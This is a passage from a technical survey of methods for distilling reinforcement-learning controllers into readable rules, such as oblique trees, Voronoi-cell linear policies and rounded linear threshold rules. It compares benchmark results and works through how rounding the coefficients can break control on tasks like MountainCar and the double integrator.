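| Pendulum | 92 (59) | 93 (1,625) | 95 (250) | 60 (43) |
| LunarLander | 90 (316) | 39 (4,099) | 88 (1,161) | 79 (137) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 (19) | 85 (848) | 82 (27) | 78 (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 (146) | 5 (4,147) | 69 (1,595) | 7 (94) |
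| Reacher | 80 (457) | 56 (3,328) | 81 (4,820) | 42 (212) |
| Swimmer | 90 (62) | 95 (2,384) | 101 (2,761) | 87 (109) |
| Hopper | 89 (720) | 17 (4,238) | 86 (850) | 85 (287) |
| Half Cheetah | 78 (3,215) | 47 (6,032) | 85 (7,500) | 46 (721) |

(Returns in Pendulum and Reacher are negative, so the percentages there make sense only as the teacher's return divided by the student's.)

Single-variable trees failed badly on five tasks. On the other four they did as well as ORCAID or slightly better, but they were 8 to 45 times as large. The size measure exaggerates that difference because it multiplies the number of variables by the number of leaves, although each test in a tree uses only one variable.

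Cubist's results were much closer to ORCAID's. Cubist had a higher return on four tasks, most clearly on Swimmer, and a lower error on held-out states on seven tasks. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that ORCAID represents the teacher more accurately than existing methods. ORCAID's models were consistently smaller than Cubist's, and ORCAID also did much better on the double pendulum. On Half Cheetah, the summary table gives ORCAID 78%, but a more detailed table gives 84% for a model of the same depth and size, which would nearly close the gap to Cubist.

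RuleFit was smaller than ORCAID on six tasks, usually with a much lower return, but on Hopper its return came within four points of ORCAID's at well under half the size. ORCAID's Half Cheetah rules, with a size of 3,215, are too large for anyone to read.

More regions don't always help. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues limited Cubist to one rule on Inverted Pendulum, which produced a single linear formula with no boundaries. This controller averaged 101% of the teacher's return. Models with more rules had lower errors on held-out states but averaged between 63% and 98%. A controller that only has to stay near one balanced position may need only one region.

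Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the returns, again with sizes in brackets:

| Version | Pendulum, depth 3 | Swimmer, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92 (59) | 90 (62) |
| Constant actions in the leaves | 78 (67) | 83 (78) |
| No DAgger loop | 92 (55) | 72 (38) |
| No merging | 90 (69) | 89 (78) |
| Only five clusters | 68 (59) | 70 (50) |

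Merging made the students 14% to 21% smaller without lowering the return. The number of clusters mattered most on both tasks, which is a reason to examine the training states before adjusting the split search. The study gives no error margins for these figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The regions can also help find a teacher's mistakes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reversed the sign of a variable in a rule's inequalities, so that the rule applied in a mirrored region, and used the rule in place of the teacher there. On LunarLander, the best set of mirrored rules raised the teacher's return by 8.2%. Such an improvement suggests that the teacher has not fully learned the task's symmetry.

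### Regions around points

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) defines regions by points instead of inequalities. Each region has one representative point, called a codeword, and a state belongs to the region whose codeword is nearest. Each of these regions, known as Voronoi cells, has its own linear formula for each action.

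The program starts with a single cell. Each round, it runs the teacher for one episode, assigns each state and action to a cell, and trains the formulas. At regular intervals, it goes through the latest episode and averages the squared error of the current cell's formula over the steps since the path entered that cell. If the average exceeds a limit and the current state is far enough from the cell's codeword, that state becomes the codeword of a new cell. For continuous MountainCar, the limits were 0.00001 for the error and 0.04 for the distance.

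At other intervals, the program compares the formulas of neighbouring cells and removes one of the two cells if no coefficient differs by 0.3 or more. This threshold is the same for every coefficient, regardless of the scale of its variable. A difference of 0.3 in the weight on velocity is enough to keep both cells, although it changes the push by at most 0.021 because the car's speed never exceeds 0.07. A difference of 0.29 in the offset changes the push by 0.29, but the program still removes one of the cells if no other coefficient differs by 0.3 or more.

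The outcome depends partly on chance, so Deproost and colleagues repeated the distillation many times from one teacher per task and ran each student for 1,000 episodes. In SimpleGoal, a point must cross a square to one corner without entering a pit in the middle. The 85 students averaged a return of 12.7 (standard deviation 8.4), while the teacher averaged 16.6 (standard deviation 3.1). More than one run in eight was an outlier, and these averaged −8.0. Entering the pit carries a penalty of 10, so many of those runs probably ended there.

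The 40 students for continuous MountainCar had an average return of 93.53, negligibly different from the teacher's 93.48, but their returns varied more, from 71.05 to 94.68, while the teacher's stayed between 93.36 and 93.62. Deproost and colleagues report a higher median for the students, but their table gives the students and the teacher identical quartiles to three decimals. These quartiles don't fit the outlier limits in the text, so the table may repeat the teacher's figures by mistake.

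A cell is harder to state as a rule than a region with explicit thresholds, because its edges depend on all the neighbouring codewords. With ordinary straight-line distance, the states equally far from codewords c₁ and c₂ satisfy

2(c₂ − c₁)·x = |c₂|² − |c₁|²

This boundary is linear, so the cell is defined by a list of linear threshold tests, one for each neighbour. Deproost and colleagues use Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in the separate variables and can make a boundary bend. For example, the boundary between the codewords (0, 0) and (2, 1) follows x = 1.5 below y = 0, x + y = 1.5 between y = 0 and y = 1, and x = 0.5 above y = 1.

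The best MountainCar student has 32 cells and 160 constants. To find its push for a car at rest at p = −0.5, a reader has to compare 32 distances. The nearest codeword is (−0.481, −0.015), at a distance of 0.034, compared with 0.037 for (−0.463, 0). The nearest codeword's formula, 1.125p + 0.788v − 0.44, gives a full push to the left. Measuring velocity in different units would move the cells, because the distance adds the difference in velocity to the difference in position. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the cells are difficult to interpret and suggest that a future version define regions along the axes, as trees do.

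### Refitting oblique trees on the states they reach

The shallow oblique trees of Engelhardt and colleagues come from a procedure called ITER, which resembles DAgger but selects trees by their return. ITER starts with 20,000 states from the teacher's runs, fits ten trees from different random starting points, and runs each tree for 100 episodes. It then takes 1,000 states reached by the best tree so far, labels them with the teacher's actions, and fits ten more trees to the enlarged data. It repeats this for ten rounds. Selecting by return is useful because the quality of an oblique tree varies a lot with its random starting point.

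On LunarLander, oblique trees trained only on the teacher's own runs did not reach the pass mark at any depth up to 10, whereas ITER reached it at depth 2. Trees trained on random states from a box around the teacher's path also reached it at depth 2. On MountainCar, the box method needed depth 5, while ITER needed only depth 1. The box included states that the teacher never visits, and its actions there were wrong. ITER is slower, taking 1,189 seconds on Acrobot compared with 125 for the teacher's runs alone.

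The depth-1 MountainCar tree is a single boundary, v = 0.0089p + 0.0042. It nearly coincides with the boundary of Li and colleagues' DQN rule, v = 0.013p + 0.0033, although the two groups used different fitting methods.

Engelhardt and colleagues also interpreted individual boundaries in a larger tree by plotting the state's distance from each boundary over an episode. For some boundaries, the distance shrinks to nearly zero and stays there, which means the controller steers the system onto the boundary and holds it there. For others, the state keeps crossing from one side to the other, and these boundaries determine when the controller makes the pushes that add energy.

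The first test in a Pendulum tree is a holding test. Near upright, its boundary is ω = −5.3·sin θ. Since ω is the rate at which θ changes, a rod that stays on this line halves its lean every 0.13 seconds. The weights of an oblique test can therefore have a clear physical meaning even when the weighted sum looks arbitrary. A follow-up, *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024), moved the method from simulation to a real robotic task.

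### Training the splits by gradient

Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments, can't directly train a tree's yes-or-no tests. SYMPOL makes this training possible with a straight-through operator, but the function it improves is then slightly different from the one it uses. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) avoids this mismatch with DTSemNet, a neural network whose output is always identical to that of a hard oblique tree.

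This is possible because each leaf can be given a score equal to minus the total amount by which the state fails the tests on the way to that leaf. The state passes every test on the way to the leaf that the tree would choose, so that leaf scores zero. Every other leaf scores less, so picking the leaf with the highest score gives the tree's answer.

The three-action MountainCar tree uses the tests 39.067v − 1.732p − 0.521 and 14.355v + 0.558p − 0.684. For a car at rest at p = −0.5, the tests give 0.345 and −0.963. Pushing right requires a positive first result and a negative second one. Both conditions are met, so it scores 0. Pushing left requires a negative first result and scores −0.345, while coasting requires a positive second result and scores −0.963. The scores change gradually with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. Panda and colleagues build their network from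 sums and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

Graded actions are harder because the program has to train the boundaries and the leaf formulas together. If the program trains only the chosen leaf's formula on a state, the neighbouring formulas stay untrained there, and moving the state to another leaf increases the error at first. The tree then tends to keep sending states to the same few leaves. Panda and colleagues begin by combining the outputs of several of the highest-scoring leaves and gradually reduce the number to one. They describe this as free of approximation because the program always trains exactly the function it evaluates. That function is a blend of leaves at first and becomes a hard tree only when the number reaches one.

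On prediction tasks with a continuous output, this method was more accurate than TAO, a leading non-gradient method for oblique trees, on 80% of the datasets. Panda and colleagues' earlier version, which used a straight-through operator, was less accurate than TAO on 60%. In reinforcement learning with up to ten actions and 32 state variables, the trees matched neural networks and clearly beat both distilled trees and other gradient-trained ones. With graded actions, the methods differed less. Panda and colleagues trained these controllers directly, without a teacher, but fitting a student to a teacher's recorded actions is an ordinary prediction problem, so the same network could be used for distillation.

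## Rounding the constants

A fitting program reports each constant to about sixteen digits. Rounding makes the rule short enough to read and check by hand, and a rule with whole-number constants can run on a chip without floating-point hardware. Rounding also changes the rule slightly. Some rules work just as well with every constant rounded to a single digit, while others fail after a change in the third decimal place.

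### The procedure

```
1. convert the weights and offset back to the original units
2. multiply the whole rule by a positive factor to fix its scale
3. round the weights
4. refit the offset to the rounded weights, then round it
5. run the rounded rule on the system
```

For step 1, suppose the program fitted weights u₁, …, uₙ and an offset c to standardised variables, and that variable i had mean mᵢ and spread sᵢ. In the original units, the constants are

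```
wᵢ = uᵢ / sᵢ
b  = c − (u₁·m₁/s₁ + … + uₙ·mₙ/sₙ)
```

The same formulas work for variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with mᵢ as the variable's smallest value and sᵢ as its range.

Fixing the rule's scale in step 2 matters because the effect of rounding to two decimals depends on that scale. Rounding to two decimals damages the MountainCar rule 0.013p − v + 0.0033 but not its equivalent, 13p − 1000v + 3.3. Scaling the rule so that one weight is exactly 1 or −1 is convenient because that weight then has no rounding error.

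Step 4 corrects part of the error from rounding the weights in step 3. An error e in the weight of variable i changes the weighted sum by e·xᵢ. If xᵢ stays near some typical value, most of that change is the same in every state, and a new offset can cancel it. The weights are now fixed, so only the offset has to be found. The program calculates the weighted sum without the offset for every recorded state, sorts the results, and tries a switching point between each neighbouring pair. It keeps the one with the fewest disagreements with the teacher. For each variable, a quicker version adds (old weight − rounded weight) × (average value near the boundary) to the offset.

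### How far rounding can move the score

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step q changes each constant by at most q/2. The score, meaning the weighted sum plus offset, therefore changes by at most

(q/2)·(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| + 1)

The final 1 in the bound comes from the offset, and any constant that was already exact adds nothing to the bound. Rounding can change the action only in states whose margin is smaller than the bound. The bound is for the worst case, in which every rounding error has the most harmful sign. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, the typical change is about 0.29·q·√(x₁² + … + xₙ² + 1), which is much smaller than the bound when there are many variables.

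How far a weight can be rounded depends on the range of its variable. In MountainCar, an error of 0.005 in the weight on position changes the score by up to 0.006, because the position can be as far as 1.2 from zero. The same error in the weight on velocity changes the score by at most 0.00035, because the speed never exceeds 0.07. The most a variable can change the score is its weight times its range, which is 0.013 × 1.8 = 0.023 for position and 1 × 0.14 = 0.14 for velocity. Position can therefore change the score about a sixth as much as velocity can, although its weight is only about 1/77 as large.

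Whether a score change matters also depends on the size of the differences the rule must detect. At p = −0.5, rounding the position weight and the offset to two decimals can change the MountainCar score by up to 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075. A car that starts there doesn't exceed a speed of 0.01 on its first swing, so the largest possible error is at least three quarters of the car's top speed on that swing.

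CartPole is far less sensitive to rounding. Rounded to one decimal, the PPO rule becomes −0.2p − 0.5v − θ − ω, with no offset. If the cart is within 0.5 of the centre and slower than 0.5, the rounding changes the score by at most 0.0164, while a single push changes it by about 0.19. The rounded rule therefore seldom switches more than one step earlier or later than the original.

An error in the CartPole offset has an especially mild effect. The cart settles around the one position where the score is zero when the pole is upright and everything is at rest. For the PPO rule, this position is p = 0.0014/0.193 = 0.007. An offset error of 0.05 would move it by 0.26, on a track that extends 2.4 to each side.

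### A MountainCar rule that fails at the second decimal

The DQN rule for MountainCar that Li and colleagues published, "push left if 0.013p − v + 0.0033 is positive", has no such tolerance. The following approximate calculation, which is not in their paper, treats the steps as smooth motion and the car's swings as small.

The car starts every episode at rest, at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. When v = 0, the score is negative for any position below −0.254, so the rule always pushes right first. Under a constant push right, the car's acceleration is 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p), which is zero at p = −0.386.

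The car swings around the position −0.386. Close to that point, the acceleration back towards it is 0.0075·sin(3 × 0.386) = 0.00687 per unit of distance. Its square root, 0.083, is the rate of the swing in radians per step, so a full swing takes about 76 steps. A car that starts a distance A to the left of −0.386 reaches a top speed of about 0.083·A on the way back.

The rule pushes left only when the velocity falls below 0.013p + 0.0033. At p = −0.386 this boundary is at −0.0017. Because the boundary slopes, the car reaches it exactly when A·√(0.083² + 0.013²) exceeds 0.0017, or A > 0.0205. A car that starts less than 0.0205 to the left of −0.386, which means above −0.407, never moves left fast enough, so the rule pushes right for the whole episode and the car scores −200. Starting positions are spread evenly over a width of 0.2, so this happens in about 0.007/0.2 = 3.5% of episodes.

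The car needs to cross the boundary only once to escape. A car that starts just below −0.407 gets its first push left near the middle of the swing and runs back to about −0.97. A steady push right then takes it to the flag. Whether an episode succeeds therefore depends on a velocity difference of a few ten-thousandths.

The same calculation for rounded versions of the rule gives:

| Rounding | Push left if this is positive | Boundary velocity at p = −0.386 | Stuck if the start is above | Share of starts stuck |
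|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.013p − v + 0.0033 | −0.0017 | −0.407 | 3.5% |
| Three decimals | 0.013p − v + 0.003 | −0.0020 | −0.411 | 5.3% |
| Two decimals | 0.01p − v | −0.0039 | −0.433 | 16% |
| One decimal | −v | 0 | – | none |
| One significant figure | 0.01p − v + 0.003 | −0.0009 | −0.397 | none |
| Weight 0.01, offset refitted | 0.01p − v + 0.002 | −0.0019 | −0.409 | 4.4% |

The curvature of the valley and the discrete time steps change these limits by less than 0.001. In the one-significant-figure row, the limit lies outside the range of starting positions, so no run gets stuck.

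Rounding to one decimal does better than rounding to two. At p = −0.386 the position term is −0.0050 and the offset is +0.0033, so they largely cancel. Rounding to two decimals removes the whole offset but only about a quarter of the position term, which lowers the boundary by 0.0021. Rounding to one decimal removes both and leaves the rule "push the way you are moving".

Refitting the offset after rounding the weight to 0.01 gives 0.0033 − 0.003 × 0.386, or about 0.002. This brings the share of stuck starts almost back to that of the printed rule. An offset of 0.003 leaves even fewer starts stuck, but it is a worse imitation because it moves the boundary further from the original. Refitting on the teacher's actions can only restore the fitted rule, including its faults. The closed-loop test in step 5 can show whether a less exact copy controls the car better.

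Such a test needs enough episodes to catch a rule that sometimes gets stuck. The two-decimal rule has a 17% chance of getting through ten episodes without getting stuck, and the printed rule has a 70% chance.

### Decimals and significant figures

Rounding to a fixed number of decimals limits the absolute error in each constant, regardless of the size of the variable it multiplies. Rounding to significant figures limits the relative error, so each term in the sum keeps roughly its size whatever units the variable has. Rounding to one significant figure changes a constant by at most a third, and rounding to two changes it by less than 5%.

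Rounding to decimal places and rounding to significant figures differ most when the variables are large. Qian and Zhao fitted a formula for Ms. Pac-Man to features with values in the thousands, so its weights are tiny. In their worked example, the formula gives 6.37, and the weight 0.000277 multiplies a feature value of 6,628.8 to add 1.84 to that result. Rounding to two decimals makes all the weights zero, so the formula gives 7.37 in every state. Rounding to three decimals leaves only one nonzero weight, which becomes −0.001 instead of −0.000566, and lowers the example's result to 5.49. Rounding the five weights to two significant figures changes the result by only about 0.04.

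Rounding to significant figures can still fail when large terms cancel, and the good result for MountainCar was partly luck. If the fitted rule had been 0.0151p − v + 0.0034, about 8% of starts would have got stuck. Rounding that rule to one significant figure gives 0.02p − v + 0.003, which leaves about 21% stuck. A sensible rule of thumb is to start with two significant figures, calculate how much each rounding error changes the score near the boundary, and add a digit wherever that change is comparable with the margins there.

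### Rounding the output to an action

A formula fitted to numbered actions needs a second kind of rounding, because its output is rarely a whole number. In a worked example for Ms. Pac-Man, *ReShap* gets 6.76 from its formula for the PPO teacher and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives action 7. Qian and Zhao's related paper of October 2025 instead rounds down (takes the floor), which would give action 6. In the game's standard numbering, action 6 moves up and left and action 7 moves down and right, so the two conventions send Ms. Pac-Man in opposite directions. The examples in Qian and Zhao's paper, 6.37 and 9.01, give the same action under either convention.

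Taking the floor of a number is the same as subtracting 0.5 and rounding to the nearest integer, so switching between the two methods is equivalent to changing the offset by 0.5. Rounding to the nearest suits a least-squares fit. If the teacher takes action 7 throughout a region and the formula's predictions there scatter closely around 7, rounding to the nearest always gives 7, but flooring gives 6 for any prediction just below 7. That may be half of the predictions, however accurate the formula is.

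The damage from flooring again depends on the task. With CartPole's actions numbered 0 and 1, flooring would make the student push right only when the formula's output reaches 1 instead of 0.5. For the PPO formula in *ReShap*, which has a position weight of 0.892, this would move the cart's resting place from about −0.01 to 0.55, still well inside the track. Flooring doesn't explain linear regression's poor results on the video games, because linear regression was still the weakest student in *ReShap*, which rounded outputs to the nearest integer.

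A rule's printed constants may be too imprecise to determine its rounded output. In the RoadRunner example in *ReShap*, a formula with thirteen non-zero terms gives 8.52, which rounds to action 9. To three decimals the result is 8.524, which is 0.024 above the 8.5 threshold between actions 8 and 9. Most weights are printed to three significant figures and multiply feature values of up to 11.7. In the worst case, the missing digits could change the result by 0.030, enough to change the action. The typical error is only about 0.006, so action 9 is very likely correct, but a reader can't be certain from the printed formula.

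### Whether the printed constants are the tested ones

A published return applies to the printed rule only if it was measured with the printed constants, and Li and colleagues don't say whether theirs were. This hardly matters for CartPole, because the missing digits are far too small to affect the pole's balance. For the DQN rule in MountainCar, one constant could have been anywhere from 0.0125 to 0.0135 before rounding, and the other anywhere from 0.00325 to 0.00335. Across those ranges, the car would get stuck on 2% to 5% of starts, and ten episodes are too few to tell those rates apart.

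As printed, the other two MountainCar rules (PPO and A2C) only ever push right, so the car would never reach the goal and would always score −200. But both rules beat their teachers in the published test, so the printed rules can't be the ones that Li and colleagues ran.

Rounding can't explain the difference. The PPO rule is 0.35p − v − 0.3, and the most favourable constants that round to these digits are 0.355 and −0.25. Even then, the rule could push left only beyond p = 0.507, but the episode ends when the car reaches the flag at p = 0.5. The A2C rule's velocity boundary stays below −0.11 whatever the missing digits are, but the car's velocity never falls below −0.07. A misprint or a change of units is a more likely explanation.

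Printed trees and region rules can have the same problem, as the shortened trees in *ReShap* do. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print the two action formulas of their MountainCar student to one decimal, with variables rescaled from 0 to 1. The missing digits can change the push by up to 0.1 in the formula 0.8p + 0.4 and by up to 0.15 in 0.6p − 0.5v − 0.9. These errors are modest because the push can range from −1 to 1 and the inequalities determine its direction.

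Errors in the inequalities can matter more, because they can send a state to a different formula. The four-region Pendulum student from the previous section is meant to hold the rod at rest upright. In that state the rescaled values are c = 1, s = 0.5 and w = 0.5, assuming the rescaling covers the full ranges. Inequality A requires 0.24s + 0.97w to be at least 0.60, and the sum is 0.605. Inequality C requires 0.39s + 0.87w − 0.30c to be at least 0.33, and the sum is exactly 0.33. Rounding to two decimals can change the first comparison by up to 0.01 and the second by up to 0.015, which is enough to reverse either one. The printed rules therefore don't determine the torque at the balance point, which could be 1.1, 0.5 or 1.5.

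The fix takes little work. After rounding, the engineer can load the printed constants back into the program, run the closed-loop test again and report the return from that run. The full-precision constants can go in a separate file.

### Choosing whole numbers from the start

Rounding treats each constant separately, but the rule's decision depends on their combined effect. Suppose a machine has three warning lights, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the teacher stops it when at least two are on. A fitted rule might be "stop if 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c − 0.6 is positive". Rounded to whole numbers, this becomes "stop if −1 is positive", so the machine never stops. Yet the whole-number rule "stop if a + b + c − 1 is positive" matches the teacher exactly.

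Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method that searches for such rules directly, in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2016). A scoring system is a linear threshold rule that a doctor can apply by adding up a few points. Their program, SLIM, restricts every weight to a small set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, and minimises

(share of examples misclassified) + C·(number of non-zero weights)

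where C sets how much accuracy the user will give up to remove one variable. An additional tiny penalty on the size of the weights picks the simplest of several equivalent rules, such as a + b + c − 1 over its double. For distillation, the examples would be recorded states and the correct answers the teacher's actions.

The search is an integer programming problem. A solver divides the possible weights into groups and discards a group once it has proved that no rule in it can beat the best one found so far. If the solver finishes, it returns the best rule of that form on the recorded data, which rounding can't guarantee. The search can take a long time because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constants. Five constants with 21 possible values each, as in CartPole, give about 4 million combinations, and a computer can try them all, but seventeen constants give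 about 3 × 10²².

Continuous measurements also need suitable units. No whole numbers between −10 and 10 can express the ratio of 13 to 1000 in the MountainCar rule. If V is the velocity in hundredths, however, the rule becomes 1.3p − V + 0.33. Rounding this directly gives p − V, the two-decimal rule that leaves 16% of starts stuck. Multiplying it by 3 first gives 3.9p − 3V + 0.99, which rounds to

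4p − 3V + 1

This rule leaves 4.0% of starts stuck, calculated as above, which is close to the 3.5% for the printed rule. Trying a few dozen scale factors before rounding is therefore often a good alternative to a full integer search, and it takes less computation.

A general bound gives a scale that is always large enough. Treat the offset as one more weight, on a variable that always equals 1, so that there are n + 1 constants. Scale the list of constants to length 1, multiply it by N, and round to whole numbers. The rounding errors together form a list of length at most √(n + 1)/2. No recorded state can change its action if

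N > L·√(n + 1) / (2γ)

where L is the length of the longest state, including the extra 1, and γ is the smallest margin of any recorded state before the multiplication by N. Ustun and Rudin prove a bound of this form for SLIM. For MountainCar in its original units, L is about 1.56, and a smallest margin of 0.0003 gives N = 4,500. The single-digit rule shows how pessimistic this can be, though that rule does change the action in a few states.

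### How large whole-number weights may have to be

Saburo Muroga showed that whole-number weights of at most (n + 1)^((n+1)/2) / 2ⁿ are enough for any linear threshold rule over n inputs that are each 0 or 1. This classical bound is about 440,000 for 16 inputs and 4.5 × 10³⁹ for 64. Johan Håstad proved in *On the Size of Weights for Threshold Gates* (1994) that some rules need weights of nearly this size. Their largest weight grows like n^(n/2), apart from a factor that is at most exponential in n.

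A simpler rule, which tests whether one ten-digit binary number is larger than another, shows why weights can grow quickly. The natural linear version gives the digits weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, positive for the first number and negative for the second. The weights have to grow like this because a high digit must outweigh all the lower digits of the other number combined.

A rule that is allowed a few mistakes can use much smaller weights. Comparing only the top five digits takes weights of at most 16. This rule is wrong only when the top five digits agree and the first number is larger in the bottom five, which happens for 1.5% of pairs if all pairs are equally likely.

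Rocco Servedio proved in *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* (2007) that every linear threshold rule can be approximated by one with small whole-number weights. For any permitted share of errors ε, the approximation disagrees with the original on at most that share of inputs, and its weights are at most about √n · 2^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a fixed ε, the weights grow only with the square root of n, instead of faster than exponentially.

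The theorem has little practical use for small controllers. With ε = 0.1, the factor 2^(1/ε²) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even without the omitted factors, the theorem improves on Muroga's bound for exact rules only with more than about fifty inputs.

It also assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is rarely true of a controller in closed loop. Suppose the two binary numbers are the levels in two tanks, and the controller opens a valve whenever the first level is higher, to keep them equal. If the controller works well, the top five digits nearly always agree, and the shorter rule can no longer detect which level is higher. The 1.5% of pairs on which the rule fails are then among those that occur most often. The theorems also don't cover continuous variables such as position and velocity, for which the margins of the visited states determine the precision needed.

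### Bounding the loss of return in advance

It would be useful to know, before running a rule, how much return a given rounding can lose. *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (Peng, 2026) proves bounds on the return lost through rounding, but they apply to rounding the share of the time that a policy uses a new action, not the coefficients of a rule.

The setting is a system with a finite number of states and fully known behaviour. The engineer may replace the existing action with a proposed one in only a limited number of states. An optimiser may return a mixture, such as using the proposed action half the time in every state, but the deployed policy must either always or never use it in a given state.

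This can greatly reduce the return. In one of Peng's examples, the system starts in one of several states that give no reward. The existing action keeps it there, while the proposed action moves it to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step. The engineer is allowed to change the action in half of the starting states. With γ = 0.95, choosing between the two actions with equal probability in every starting state gives a discounted return of 18.1, while always taking the proposed action in half of the starting states and the existing action in the rest gives an average of 9.5.

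The bounds can be very loose over long horizons. On one set of test problems with γ = 0.95, the bound available before rounding was typically 402 times the actual loss. A tighter bound, which follows the path of the rounding procedure, was typically 2.08 times the loss, but it is available only during rounding. Peng also points out that any policy that passes a test based on a valid bound also passes one based on an exact calculation of its return. On another set of problems, the exact calculation showed that the rounded policy would improve on the existing one in all 139 cases, while the bound available before rounding could show this in 103.

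None of this gives a usable bound for a rounded threshold rule, but one calculation could be adapted. Peng calculates the lowest and highest return possible for any policy that chooses freely between the two actions in the editable states. For a threshold rule, the editable states would be those with a margin below the rounding bound, since rounding can change the action only there. Every rounding to that step would then be guaranteed at least the lowest return. For MountainCar, the engineer would first have to replace the continuous states with a grid, which adds its own error. The bound would also be pessimistic, because it lets the action change independently in each state near the boundary, while an actual rounding moves the whole boundary at once. For a simulator that runs thousands of episodes in a few minutes, testing the rounded rule directly is easier and more informative.

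## Why small coefficient changes can break a rule

A small change in a coefficient moves the boundary slightly, so the rule chooses the other action for states between the old boundary and the new one. Often this only makes the system switch a moment earlier or later. But sometimes the original actions in those states were what damped the motion, and without them the controller never finishes its task.

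### A unit mass and one coefficient

A mass of 1 slides without friction along a line. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the controller has to bring it to rest at x = 0 by pushing with a force of 1 to the left or right:

u = −sign(x + kv)

The controller pushes left when x + kv is positive and right when it is negative. Engineers call the system it controls a double integrator. Bernstein and Rao (2001) describe this system as one of the most fundamental in control, since it represents any single straight-line or turning motion.

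The energy E = v²/2 + |x| shows what the rule does over time. It changes at the rate

dE/dt = v·u + v·sign(x) = v·[sign(x) − sign(x + kv)]

The bracket is zero unless x and x + kv have opposite signs. If k is above 0, the signs differ only when the mass is close to x = 0 and moving towards it. The rule then brakes the mass before it reaches x = 0, so E falls at the rate 2|v| and the swings shrink. If k = 0, the bracket is always zero, so E never changes and the mass keeps repeating the same swing. If k is below 0, the rule keeps pushing the mass onwards for a moment after it has passed x = 0, so each swing is larger than the last.

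With k = 0.04, a mass starts at rest at x = 1. Under a constant push left, v = −t and x = 1 − t²/2, so x + 0.04v reaches zero at t = 1.375, when x = 0.055. The push then switches to the right. The mass covers the remaining 0.055 against the push and loses 2 × 0.055 = 0.11 of energy. E has fallen by 11% by the first crossing of x = 0, and the mass turns round at x = −0.89. If A is the distance from x = 0 at a turning point, √(2A + k²) falls by exactly 2k on each swing. The mass crosses x = 0 seventeen times and settles after about 25 units of time.

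Rounding k = 0.04 to one decimal place gives 0, which removes the damping. The mass then swings between 1 and −1 forever. With k = −0.01, the first swing ends at −1.028 and later ones go further.

Switching a time τ too late has roughly the same effect as reducing k by τ. A controller that reads the state every 0.1 time units switches about 0.05 late on average, so k = 0.04 gives no reliable damping even if k isn't rounded.

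### Why the share of flipped actions is a poor guide

On the first swing of the k = 0.04 controller, the rounded rule would choose a different action only 1.5% of the time. Over the whole run until the mass settles, the figure is about 3%. By the usual measure of fidelity this is a very good student. Two other students for the same system have much lower fidelity but work:

| Teacher's sum | Student's sum | Teacher's actions that flip | Student in closed loop |
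|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.04v | x | 3% | swings forever |
| x + 0.5v | x + 0.3v | 20% | overshoots once, then settles |
| x + 0.5v, already at rest | x + 0.5v + 0.02 | 50% | settles at x = −0.02 |

In the second row, the teacher takes a mass from rest at x = 1 to the target in 2 units of time. The student brakes later, overshoots to −0.31 and is within 0.02 of the target after about 3.3 units.

The third row assumes that the controller acts every 0.02 units. Once the mass has arrived, the teacher alternates between left and right. The student's larger offset makes it choose left in all of those states, so its action differs from the teacher's half the time. When the student runs the system, the same offset moves the resting place by only 0.02.

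The share of flipped actions doesn't measure how the flips affect the motion. In the first row, every flip replaces an action that would have removed energy, and the student repeats the mistake on every swing. In the other two rows, the student still brakes, but at slightly different places. The DQN rule for MountainCar fails in a related way, because a few states near the middle of the valley determine whether the car escapes.

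### Straight and curved boundaries

Braking at full force from speed |v| takes a distance of v²/2. The fastest way to reach x = 0 and stop there is therefore to push towards it until the remaining distance equals v²/2, and then to brake. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) gives the resulting boundary as a known theorem:

x + sign(v)·v²/2 = 0

The rule pushes left when this sum is positive and right when it is negative. When the system starts from rest at x = 1, the rule switches from left to right at x = 0.5, and the system reaches x = 0 after 2 units of time. From rest at any distance A, the trip takes 2√A.

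A straight boundary can match the curve for only one starting distance, A = 4k². With k = 0.5, that distance is 1, so the teacher in the second row of the table takes the fastest route. From x = 4, the same line switches at 1.19 instead of 2, and the mass overshoots to −1.63. From x = 0.25, the line switches at 0.18 instead of 0.125, so the mass brakes too early and approaches the target slowly.

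### Sliding and chattering

The slow approach is called *sliding*. When the speed is below k, the rule pushes the state back to the boundary line from either side. Above the line, the rule pushes left and x + kv changes at the rate v − k, which is negative, while below the line the rate is v + k, which is positive. The state can't leave the line, so it moves along it, with x = −kv, and its distance from the target shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/k). The distance halves every 0.35 time units for k = 0.5 and every 3.5 for k = 5. A large k is therefore less sensitive to rounding than a small one, but it makes the final approach slower.

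In theory, a sliding controller switches infinitely often, but a real one switches at a limited rate and *chatters*, rapidly alternating between pushing left and right while the state zigzags across the line. Chattering wears out moving parts, heats electrical ones and can make a machine vibrate. It can also happen with the curved boundary. *Time-optimal control* gives the rule as a short program with a separate case for states exactly on the curve, but calculated positions and velocities rarely land there exactly, so the program can keep switching from one side to the other.

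Replacing the jump with a steep ramp, like the clipped formula for continuous MountainCar, removes most of the chattering if the machine allows graded pushes. If it doesn't, the controller can use two thresholds, pushing left once x + kv rises above 0.05 and right only once x + kv falls below −0.05. With k = 0.5, this reduces switching near the target from as many as 50 times per unit of time to about 5. Between the thresholds, the controller repeats its previous action, so its action no longer depends only on the current state.

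### Large weights that nearly cancel

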